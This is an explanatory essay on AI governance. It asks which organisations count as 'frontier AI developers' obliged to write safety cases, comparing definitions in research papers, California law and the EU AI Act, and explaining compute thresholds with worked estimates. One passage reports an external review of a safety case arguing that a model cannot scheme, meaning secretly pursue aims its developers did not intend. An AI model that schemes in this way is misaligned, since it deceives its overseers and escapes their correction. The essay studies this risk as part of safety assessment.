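# Who counts as a frontier AI developer

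## How frontier AI systems are made, and what a safety case is

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI system whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced systems of its day. "General-purpose" means that it can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, summarising documents and answering scientific questions, whereas most older AI programs did one job each. Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have placed special duties on the organisations that make the most capable AI. Researchers have proposed further duties, including writing a safety case, which is a document that sets out a step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a particular system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that "frontier AI developers" write these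 documents, and defines such developers as organisations that design and train complete frontier AI systems. Many organisations help make a frontier AI system, but most of them work on only part of it.

### From raw data to a released system

The core of a frontier AI system is a model, which in practice is a very large file of numbers called weights. The weights set the strength of the connections in a neural network (a web of simple calculating units). Developers start with a network that produces nonsense, and an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights example by example until the output improves.

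The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts and published in February 2026, divides AI development into six stages: collecting data, pre-training, post-training, building the model into a system, deployment, and monitoring and updating afterwards. The stages overlap, and different organisations sometimes carry out different ones. A recent example is the model that the American company Anthropic released on 1 September 2026 under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, also outlines how the company made it.

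A team first decides on the network's architecture and size, the mix of data, and how much computation to use. Then it gathers the data. Anthropic, for example, used public web pages that its own crawler program collects, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (text that other models had generated). It then removed duplicates and filtered the result.

Pre-training is the first large training run. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, typically training it to predict the next piece of a text, and the algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information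 but is not yet a usable assistant.

The usual measure of the calculation used to train a model is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed. It is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A network with one trillion weights, all in use on every token, needs about 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) to train on 17 trillion tokens. A single chip sustaining 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to finish that run, while 50,000 such chips would need a little over three weeks. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, which is one reason lawmakers have used it as a threshold, but it does not directly measure what the finished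 model can do.

Post-training is everything that comes after that first run. Developers train the base model further on chosen examples (fine-tuning), or they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning), and they alternate training with testing until the model meets their specifications. Anthropic aimed for an assistant whose behaviour fits the company's published statement of values. It also hires crowd workers through outside platforms to choose between answers and to try to provoke harmful ones. Post-training used to be a minor final step, but since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from it and from extra computation when the model is used, rather than from larger models alone.

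At this point the developer has a model but not yet a system. A system is one or more models together with everything around them: filters that block dangerous requests or answers, tools such as a web browser, software that lets the model work through a long task in steps, and rules about who may have access. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access.

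The difference matters a good deal for safety, as the two Claude releases show, because their weights are identical. Fable 5.1 is open to the general public and has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. An attacker who gets access to Mythos 5.1 can therefore do things that Fable 5.1 would block. A system can also switch between models. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards rerouted risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

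Deployment can mean a public launch, access for a few customers through an application programming interface (API, which lets other software send requests to the model), or use by the developer's own staff. Some developers let anyone download the weights, which cannot be recalled once published. Developers that keep the weights private continue to fine-tune the model and add tools after release, so the system in use a few months later may differ from the one that passed the tests.

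### Who does what

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) identifies about 9,700 links between organisations in the AI industry, drawn from a search of more than 13,000 public documents. A reader needs to know far fewer roles than that to follow a single system.

Frontier AI development starts with chips, which NVIDIA and AMD design and TSMC manufactures using machines built by ASML. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out the computers on which much training takes place. A chip maker knows what it sold, and a cloud company knows how much computing a customer rented and for how long. Both have real power because they can refuse to supply a developer, but neither influences what the model learns. Data suppliers such as Scale AI and Mercor do, because they find or label training material. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation,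 & Prevention* (2025), a study of the parties in these supply chains, credits data suppliers with significant indirect influence on the outcome. However, each supplier sees only its own contribution to the training data.

The organisation that trains the model knows by far the most about it. It holds the weights, the training data and the test results, and it can change any of them. But researchers still understand the inner workings of models poorly, so the organisation can have the weights without knowing what the model will do. It also cannot foresee everything its customers will build.

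Some of those customers are modifiers, which train the model further for their own purposes. A modifier that has downloaded the weights can change anything, including the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Other modifiers work through a service run by the original developer. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) gives the example of two firms that fine-tuned OpenAI's models on their own legal data. In that arrangement, the customer supplies data and expertise and the developer supplies the base model and computers, so neither could have produced the result alone.

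Most product builders do not change the model's weights. They write instructions for the model, connect it to tools and databases, add filters and design the user interface. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out that they send inputs and receive outputs, often with no insight into the model itself. The businesses that buy these products can change even less, perhaps only the settings and the tasks they hand over. They know best what they will use the product for and what would happen if it failed, but they may not know about faults that someone further up the chain has already found. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no single organisation has a complete picture of how the whole system works.

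Outside evaluators are not part of this chain. They test systems and report what they find, but they cannot change anything, and they usually see only what the developer lets them see. Anthropic ran most of its September tests in-house and gave outside testers several versions of the model, some with training against harmful behaviour and some without. Britain has a government body for this work, the AI Security Institute. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to new models before release.

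One company can fill several of these roles. Google designs chips, runs a cloud business, trains the Gemini models and sells products built on them.

### The four parts of a safety case

Safety cases are much older than frontier AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In many industries, safety had meant following set design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow every rule without ever asking whether its plant was safe. To make a safety case, a company must start by assuming that the system is unsafe and then show that it is safe.

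Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and they sketch one for an imaginary frontier AI system.

The *scope* defines what the case covers. The imaginary system is a network with one trillion parameters (roughly, weights), pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP and fine-tuned to be helpful, honest and harmless. Anyone with a free account can use it through an API, and an AI assistant monitors for misuse and alerts a member of staff. The scope allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and surrounding software, and for some additional training, with a threshold at 10% of the pre-training compute. Once the system exceeds these allowances, the case expires and the developer must write a new one.

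The *objectives* define "safe enough". In the sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the probability that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million (10^-7) or more per year. This figure applies to the whole deployment, across all users, and not to each conversation. A system may be in service for only a year or two, so no developer could confirm such a small probability by observation, and the safety case has to rely almost entirely on reasoning.

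The sketch relies on an inability *argument*, which holds that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The developer picks a set of capabilities that would make catastrophe possible, draws a red line for each, and argues that the system falls short of every line. The *evidence* for these claims consists of a report on how the developer identified the risks, advice from the experts who helped to draw the lines, test results and the code that produced them, findings from outsiders who attacked the system, and a forecast of how much later improvements might increase its capabilities. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

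Inability arguments have quickly become harder to make. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, so a developer in its position could hardly argue that its model lacks this ability. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) says such arguments will probably soon fail altogether for the most capable systems. The alternatives are to argue that the safeguards work, or that the system will not use its dangerous abilities. An argument from safeguards is about the whole system, not just the model, so it would have to differ between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

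### Writing, reviewing, deciding

A safety case is meant to inform a decision, typically whether to release a system. The developer writes the case, somebody else reviews it, and a person or body, such as a board of directors or a regulator, then decides. A regulator may do both the reviewing and the deciding. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues of the AI Security Institute, describes a version in which the reviewers are a red team, whose job is to attack the argument. Either the red team or the decision-maker can send the case back to its writer with objections. Buhl and colleagues also concede that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier AI system.

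Six outsiders reviewed a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro and found gaps in it. DeepMind had argued that the model was unable to do severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend), because this would take both great stealth and an awareness of its own situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) records the reviewers' objections. One was that severe harm does not always need stealth. In July 2024, for example, a single faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers under ordinary oversight. A more basic objection was that the reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the bare language model or the model with its tools, memory and guardrails, and a reader who does not know which system a case covers cannot judge the rest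 of it.

A safety case can inform decisions other than whether to release a system. Feakins and colleagues complain that work on frontier AI focuses too much on deployment, whereas in other industries a safety case runs from early development until the system goes out of service. That criticism seems to have had some influence, or events have led to the same conclusion. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", so it was not claiming to have written one.

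Developers already publish safety frameworks, which are easy to confuse with safety cases. A safety framework is an organisation's standing policy for assessing and reducing the risks of all its frontier systems, whereas a safety case concerns one system in one setting. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, describes one process for every model that falls under the Californian and European rules it covers. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025. A safety case can draw on the framework, for example by arguing that the system stays below the framework's danger thresholds, but Buhl and colleagues insist that it must also show why a system below those thresholds is safe. If the framework is bad, the safety case should fail even if the company followed the framework exactly.

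Anyone who requires a safety case must also decide who writes it. Suppose a bank buys a customer-service assistant from a software firm, which made it by fine-tuning a model that another company had trained in a rented data centre. The bank knows the customers, the software firm knows the product, the company that trained the model knows the model, and the owner of the data centre knows how much computing the training used, so each of the four holds some of the evidence.

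## What "design and train complete systems" means

In a footnote to their October 2024 paper, Buhl and colleagues define frontier AI developers as "organizations that design and train complete frontier AI systems". Only one of those four organisations, the company that trained the model, fits this definition. They add that the term then covered only a handful of private companies, although a non-profit or a government body could in theory qualify. They also exclude downstream developers, which build products on frontier systems, so the software firm that made the bank's assistant is not a frontier AI developer.

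Jonas Schuett, one of the paper's five authors, had already used a looser definition. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) defines a frontier AI developer as any organisation that develops frontier AI models. Schuett argues that these developers need a team that checks whether their risk management works and reports to the board rather than to senior management. The exact boundary matters little for that proposal, because Schuett has in mind companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which qualify under any sensible definition. It matters more for a safety case, which somebody has to write about a particular system, because two firms might each believe that the other is the developer and leave the safety case unwritten.

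Schuett's version also depends on what "develops" means. In a separate footnote, Buhl and colleagues define development as designing, training, fine-tuning and applying safeguards. If "develops" has that meaning in Schuett's sentence, a firm that only adds filters to somebody else's frontier model could arguably count as its developer. "Design and train complete" rules that out, but each part of the phrase has its own difficulties.

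### Organisation

The word "organisation" in the 2024 definition excludes individuals. This hardly matters at present, because individuals can rarely afford to build a leading system. If training ever became cheap enough for a wealthy individual, the definition would not cover that person. The EU AI Act would, because it allows a provider to be a private individual as well as a company or a public body.

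It is harder to tell where an organisation begins and ends. A parent company might put its AI laboratory into a subsidiary that employs the researchers and trains the model, while the parent owns the data centres, funds the work and decides when to release the model. Under the plain wording, the subsidiary is the developer. It can write the safety case, since the writer and the decision-maker are supposed to be different people, but it will need information about security and computing that only the parent has.

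California's law defines an "affiliate" as any person that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. Among the law's definitions, only the one for "large" frontier developers uses the term, to add up a group's revenue. No equivalent clause adds up the computing power a group uses for training, so a parent could in principle split one training project among several subsidiaries, none of which would use enough to qualify. A court might well reject such an arrangement, but the definition of a frontier developer does not address it.

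Acquisitions raise a similar problem. Buying all of a developer's shares changes little, because the company that trained the system still exists under a new owner. But if the buyer takes only the weights, the seller still fits the 2024 definition despite no longer having the system, while the buyer falls outside it because it has designed and trained nothing. California's definition has the same weakness, since it covers a person who "has trained" a frontier model, whoever holds that model now. It would make more sense for the duty to pass to the buyer along with the weights, provided that the buyer also receives the training records under the contract. The buyer could then test, change or withdraw the system, which the seller could no longer do.

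A company can also hire a developer's staff without buying the developer. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, an American company that had trained its own large models. Inflection continued as a business, but much of the knowledge needed for a safety case had moved to Microsoft. Knowing who owned Inflection's shares or held its model weights would therefore not be a good guide to who could write one.

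In a consortium, several organisations are behind one system. For example, five companies might pool their chips, with one also supplying most of the data and another lending the engineers who run the training. If the five set up a joint company with its own staff, that company is the developer, but if they only sign a contract, no single organisation has designed and trained the complete system.

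The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a partial answer. When a consortium has different organisations develop a model for it and places that model on the market, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator but may be the consortium itself. The Commission will decide case by case, and the guidelines do not explain what the decision would depend on. They are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

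Still, the European Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and it has said that this enforcement includes fines from 2 August 2026. The members of a consortium therefore have good reason to name a coordinator in their contract and to give it a right to everyone's data and test results, which it would need to document the model. The guidelines do not seem to have changed, since the Commission's website still offered the July 2025 text on 25 August 2026.

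### Design

Designing a frontier AI system means making the decisions that come before training and choosing how the finished system should behave. This requirement excludes an organisation that only carries out somebody else's plan, such as a contractor that trains a system to a client's specification and may not know why the client chose the training data or what the system is for.

The 2024 definition joins "design" and "train" with "and", so, read literally, it requires a developer to do both. If a company designs a model and pays a contractor to run the training, neither qualifies, and the system has no developer. Buhl and colleagues can hardly have intended that. The natural fix is to count training done on a client's behalf as the client's own, just as we say a railway company built a line even when contractors laid the track.

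Under EU law, a provider is a body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. In the Commission's example, a contractor develops a model for a client and the client markets it, so the client is the provider. But if the contractor kept the rights and sold the model under its own brand, the contractor would be the provider.

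The European test therefore depends on release, which Buhl and colleagues' 2024 definition does not require. A company that trained a frontier system and kept it in a laboratory would be a frontier AI developer under that definition, but it would not have placed anything on the market. However, the Commission also counts internal use as placing on the market if the company's internal processes are essential to a product or service for others, or if they affect people's rights in the EU.

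A company may even count as a model's provider under the EU's AI Act without having had any part in making the model. Suppose a company outside the EU trains a model and supplies it to a product firm, also outside the EU, which builds it into an app and sells the app in Europe. Normally the first company is the model's provider and the product firm is responsible for the app. But if the first company has clearly ruled out any use in the EU, the product firm becomes the model's provider too. The Commission wants every general-purpose model used in the EU to comply with the Act, and this rule ensures that someone EU regulators can reach is responsible for the model. The product firm may not know how the model was made, though, so it would depend on whatever documents it could get from its supplier.

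California instead defines a frontier developer as a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. A client who orders a training run could be said to have initiated it, in which case both the client and the contractor that trained the model would count. Both would then have duties for the same model and would need to agree on who does what.

The phrase may instead be about timing. The same sentence covers computing power that a person "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that the drafters wanted the law to apply from the start of a training run rather than from its end. On that reading, the client is less clearly a frontier developer, because it would have to count as having trained the model through its contractor. The law does not define "initiate", so both readings remain open.

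### Train

"Train" excludes organisations that build products around a finished model and those that only publish ideas. Without this requirement, researchers who planned a system in detail could count as its developers even though other people built it and the researchers had no weights to test.

A cloud company that hosts a training run is harder to classify, because its chips perform every operation. California's wording points to the customer as the developer, since the customer "has used" the computing power that the cloud company supplied. The customer also picks the data, starts and stops the run, and takes the weights.

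The Commission's closest example is a company that uploads a model to an online repository run by someone else. The company remains the provider, and the host does not become one. Storing a finished model is different from running the machines that train it, but the same reasoning applies because in both cases the host supplies equipment and does not decide what the model will be. If a cloud company's own engineers start to choose the training methods or adjust the run, this reasoning no longer applies, and the company is a contractor or a partner.

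The guidelines give a more useful hint elsewhere about what "training" a model should mean. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the original developer's API, the Commission has to decide which of the two modified it. It says control over the weights may be an important factor, which would often point to the original developer. Control of the weights would also distinguish the cloud customer from the host in most cases, and an outsider can check who controls them by reading the contract.

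The 2024 definition also does not specify when an organisation becomes a developer. Buhl and colleagues suggest that safety cases could also inform the decision to begin a training run. On a strict reading, a company planning its first frontier system would become a frontier AI developer only after making the decision that the safety case was supposed to inform.

Both California and the EU avoid this problem. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts the training run, even if most of the computation still lies ahead. In the EU, the Commission expects a provider to estimate the total computation before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, well before the system is complete. A provider whose estimate falls short has to keep monitoring its use of computing power during and after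 the run, in case later training takes the model past the threshold.

### Complete

The word "complete" excludes firms that supply only part of a system, such as training examples, some of the post-training, or a content filter that is itself a trained model. Each of these firms could otherwise be said to help design and train a frontier system, and a single system might have a dozen developers. Under this definition, a system should normally have one. Having one developer is an advantage because a safety case has to hold together as one argument, and somebody must notice when the evidence about the model does not fit the evidence about the safeguards.

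The word "complete" creates a problem with companies that train a model and publish only the weights. Whoever downloads the weights has to supply the filters, the interface and the rules about access, so the company could say that it never made a complete system. Exempting it on that ground would be strange, because nobody can recall published weights. Schuett's definition avoids the problem by referring to models, as do the Californian and European laws. But a safety case is about a system, and the same weights can need two different arguments, as with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The sensible reading is that "complete" refers to whatever the organisation hands over, so a company that publishes only weights has to argue that they are safe enough to publish on their own.

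The other drawback appears when two companies share the training. If one pre-trains a base model and the other post-trains it into a capable assistant, neither alone has designed and trained the complete system. The pre-training company knows what data went in, and the post-training company knows how the assistant behaves and why. This division matters more now that post-training is no longer a minor final step.

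In its guidance, the European Commission treats a model as a single model from the start of the large pre-training run, including any later training by the provider or on the provider's behalf. If the post-training company works on behalf of the company that pre-trained the model, the latter therefore remains responsible throughout, as long as it markets the result. If the post-training company acts on its own account, the Commission regards it as a modifier, which becomes a provider only when the change is significant.

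California sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, and the total includes any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that a developer applies to an earlier model. Suppose that one company's pre-training took 8 × 10^25 operations and the other's post-training took 4 × 10^25. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, so the assistant is a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold, and neither company has done that by itself. Under a literal reading, the frontier model therefore has no frontier developer. A prosecutor could reply that the rule for adding up the operations credits the whole total to the company that did the later training. The text gives some support to each view.

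Adding the phrase "alone or jointly with others" to the definition of a frontier AI developer would cover both companies in this example, as well as the members of a consortium. EU data-protection law uses the same phrase to place responsibility on whoever decides how to use personal data, including organisations that share control over it. The companies would still have to agree on who writes the safety case, but neither could claim that nobody was responsible for it.

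### Why not just name the companies?

A few names are obvious, and a list of companies would spare lawyers most of these questions. Several lists already exist. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, promising among other things to publish safety frameworks. Four more, including the chip designer Nvidia, signed later.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The most recent list comes from the White House accord of 29 September 2026, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) that President Trump and six companies signed it.

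| Companies | Seoul commitments | Frontier Model Forum (members in May 2024) | White House accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | Signed later | No | Yes |
| Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | Yes | No | No |

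Only four companies appear on all three. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose open-weight models attracted worldwide attention in January 2025, appears on none.

The lists differ partly because they were made for different purposes. Governments organised the Seoul commitments and gathered companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and East Asia, whether or not their models were among the best. Buhl and colleagues evidently did not regard all sixteen companies as frontier AI developers, because they mention the sixteen in their paper but say their own definition covers a handful of companies. They name four companies that had already published safety frameworks, including the coding start-up Magic, which was not among the original sixteen.

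When the Forum was founded, it announced that members must develop and deploy frontier models and show a strong commitment to safety. The safety condition is reasonable for a membership organization but would be perverse as a legal test, because a developer that showed no interest in safety would not qualify and would escape the duties.

All three lists are voluntary, so a company that wanted to avoid obligations could stay off them. They also go out of date. Inflection AI signed the Seoul commitments two months after losing most of its staff to Microsoft, and after announcing that it would focus on adapting models for business customers. A law that relied on the Seoul list would have imposed its heaviest duties on Inflection and none on DeepSeek, which had not signed.

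A list can be good enough for conversation. Schuett takes this approach to "artificial intelligence", using the term in his article for whatever people generally consider to be AI, but he adds that lawmakers need something more precise. The same goes for "frontier AI developer". Most people would agree that OpenAI is one, but they would probably disagree about Nvidia, which is best known for chips but also trains models. To settle the disagreement, they would need a criterion for what makes a company a developer.

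Lists are more useful when a criterion comes first. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the class with the strictest duties. A model belongs to that class because of its capabilities or because the Commission designated it, not because its provider volunteered. A provider whose model exceeds the computing threshold can argue that the model does not belong in the class, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

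## Which systems are at the frontier

An organisation that designs and trains complete AI systems is a frontier AI developer only if at least one of those systems is a frontier system. Lawmakers and researchers identify frontier systems either by comparing a system with the best ones of its day or by setting a fixed threshold, usually an amount of training compute, and counting every model above it.

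### Comparing a system with the best

The British government defined frontier AI by comparison with existing models when it hosted the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Its definition covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" (quoted in Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" in nearly the same words, and the Act classifies general-purpose models with those capabilities as having systemic risk.

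Defining the frontier by comparison keeps the class small however fast the field moves. The European Commission expects the level to change over time. But on a strict reading, "match or exceed" would cover only the one or two best systems in the world, and a company would stop being a frontier developer on the day a rival released something better. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on the subject in 2023, distinguish a "thin" frontier of unprecedented models from a "thicker" one, which also moves over time but includes some models behind the very best. A workable comparison needs the thicker kind, so somebody has to decide how far behind the best a model can be and still count.

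Which model is the most advanced also depends on the abilities being compared, since one may be the best at mathematics and another at writing software. Under the AI Act, the Commission is supposed to specify the benchmarks and other technical tools for making this comparison. Developers use and test new models in-house before releasing them, so a company that compares its own model with the leaders' public ones may be further behind than it thinks.

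A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous after a better model comes out. Anderljung and colleagues (2023) therefore define frontier models by whether they might have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Toner and Fist object that a class defined by risk would eventually include models far behind the state of the art, which is not what people mean by "frontier". They prefer a definition that moves with the state of the art because they want governments to keep watch on models whose abilities nobody yet understands. That is a good reason to require developers to report on their newest models, but a weaker reason to limit safety cases to those models, since a safety case has to show that a system is safe enough whether or not its abilities are new.

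### A fixed amount of training compute

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. This fixed threshold substitutes for comparing models directly. A company can contest the presumption with actual or forecast benchmark results, but not by citing its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks that somebody has to manage. The filters on Claude Fable 5.1, for example, would not change the underlying model's classification. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

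In California, a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) counts as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations. This is the only test, so a company cannot have a model above the threshold exempted, and the state cannot include one below it. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published in August 2026, reports that New York, Illinois and a draft federal bill use the same threshold.

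The 10^26 figure comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the order used the number as a placeholder until the Department of Commerce could write a more detailed test. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state lawmakers kept the number.

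Neither threshold applies to specialised models, however much computing was used to train them. The Commission's examples of models that are not general-purpose include programs that only play chess or model the weather. Specialised models can still be dangerous, and Biden's order, unlike California's definition, had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

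### Working out which side a model falls on

A developer can estimate training compute with the rule of thumb mentioned earlier:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each training token. Making the prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more operations. The calculation includes only the weights used for that token. Many recent models consist of sections called experts and send each token through just a few of them, so a model with a trillion parameters may have far fewer "active" ones.

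Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens uses 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than twice the EU threshold but about a quarter of California's. Training one with 600 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens uses about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds both thresholds.

The second model's training compute is only 8% above California's threshold. If its developer trained it on 27 trillion tokens instead, the total would be 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold. The model would then not count as a frontier model in California, although few users would notice the difference.

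A developer can also estimate the total number of operations from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the run. Ten thousand chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of it, would take about 69 days to perform the 2.4 × 10^25 operations in the first example. The Commission's guidelines allow estimates based on either the hardware or the model's architecture. A developer that notifies the Commission has to give the total to two significant figures and describe how it made the estimate.

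### How many models and developers are above the lines

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably used at least 10^25 FLOP. The list runs to mid-2025 and includes models from 12 developers: Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Inflection AI, Meta, Mistral AI, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models also used that much compute.

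Far fewer were above California's threshold. The only confident estimate above it is for xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 but calls that figure speculative, and it gives no figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In mid-2025, therefore, an outsider could say with some confidence that xAI met California's threshold, but would have had to guess about the other developers.

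The numbers have probably grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects 10 notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. "Notable" models are those that are state of the art, widely cited, very expensive to train, or otherwise important.

To make the projection, Epoch AI first estimates the largest training run of each future year from how much developers will spend on chips, how much computing each dollar buys, and how long the run lasts. It then assumes that other models will be distributed below the largest much as they were between 2010 and 2024, with an adjustment for how many cluster near the top. Finally, it draws as many models from that distribution as it expects developers to publish and counts those above the threshold.

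The median projection assumes that the largest training run keeps growing by a factor of 4.6 a year, which would require a $200 billion computing cluster by 2030. Even if investment levels off and only one or two developers keep competing, Epoch AI expects about 10 models above 10^26 by 2027 and 61 by 2030. If investment booms and spreads to more companies, it expects about 80 by 2027 and 528 by 2030.

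*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a separate forecast that also uses Epoch AI's data, estimates that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

These are counts of models, and one developer may have made many of them. OpenAI had eight of the 33 models on the 2025 list. Epoch AI treats all the versions built on one large training run as a single model, whereas a regulator might count each released version separately. It leaves the number of developers to further research, although a regulator would most want that number when estimating how many safety cases to expect.

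According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a report on the start of enforcement, the European Commission was reviewing information from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. The Commission has not named the companies, so this figure can't be taken as the number above 10^25, but the list is already much longer than the one Buhl and colleagues had in mind in 2024.

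### What training compute misses

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law review article that broadly supports such thresholds, cites research suggesting that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. After three years at that rate, a developer could match it with about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixteenth as much and well below both thresholds. The rate is uncertain, with published estimates of the efficiency gain ranging from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, but even the slowest would bring a new model as capable as GPT-4 under the EU's threshold within three years.

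More and more models can reach a given level of danger while staying below the threshold, which is a serious problem if a regulator chose the threshold to mark that level. It is a minor problem if the regulator wants to find the most advanced models, because GPT-4 is no longer one of them.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that, on current trends, the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much training compute as the largest of 2025. A model trained with 1,000 times as much compute as Grok-3 would use more than 4,000 times California's threshold. A fixed compute threshold can therefore be too high to catch every dangerous model and too low to pick out the frontier. The Center for Data Innovation complains of both errors, and calls the unnecessary duties a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk.

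Reasoning models create a different difficulty because they work through a problem at length before answering, so part of their ability comes from computing at the time of use, which is not training compute. Caputo argues that laws built around large pre-training runs become less effective when companies improve their models in other ways. The argument is strongest for computing at the time of use, since California and the EU both count reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach a model to reason, as part of training compute. Two companies could run the same weights, one allowing a minute of reasoning per question and the other an hour, and no measure of training compute would distinguish between them.

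Outsiders often cannot check the numbers either, because leading developers now publish fewer details of their training. When those details are missing, Epoch AI infers a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. In Epoch's tests on models with known training compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. With an error of that size, the true figure could be as low as 2.9 × 10^25 or as high as 1.4 × 10^26, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model was above California's threshold.

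In the EU, the developer has to send its own estimate of training compute to the Commission. California's law requires frontier developers to publish a report on each new frontier model, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) does not include training compute in its list of required contents. A developer that decides it is below the threshold may never have to show anyone its calculation.

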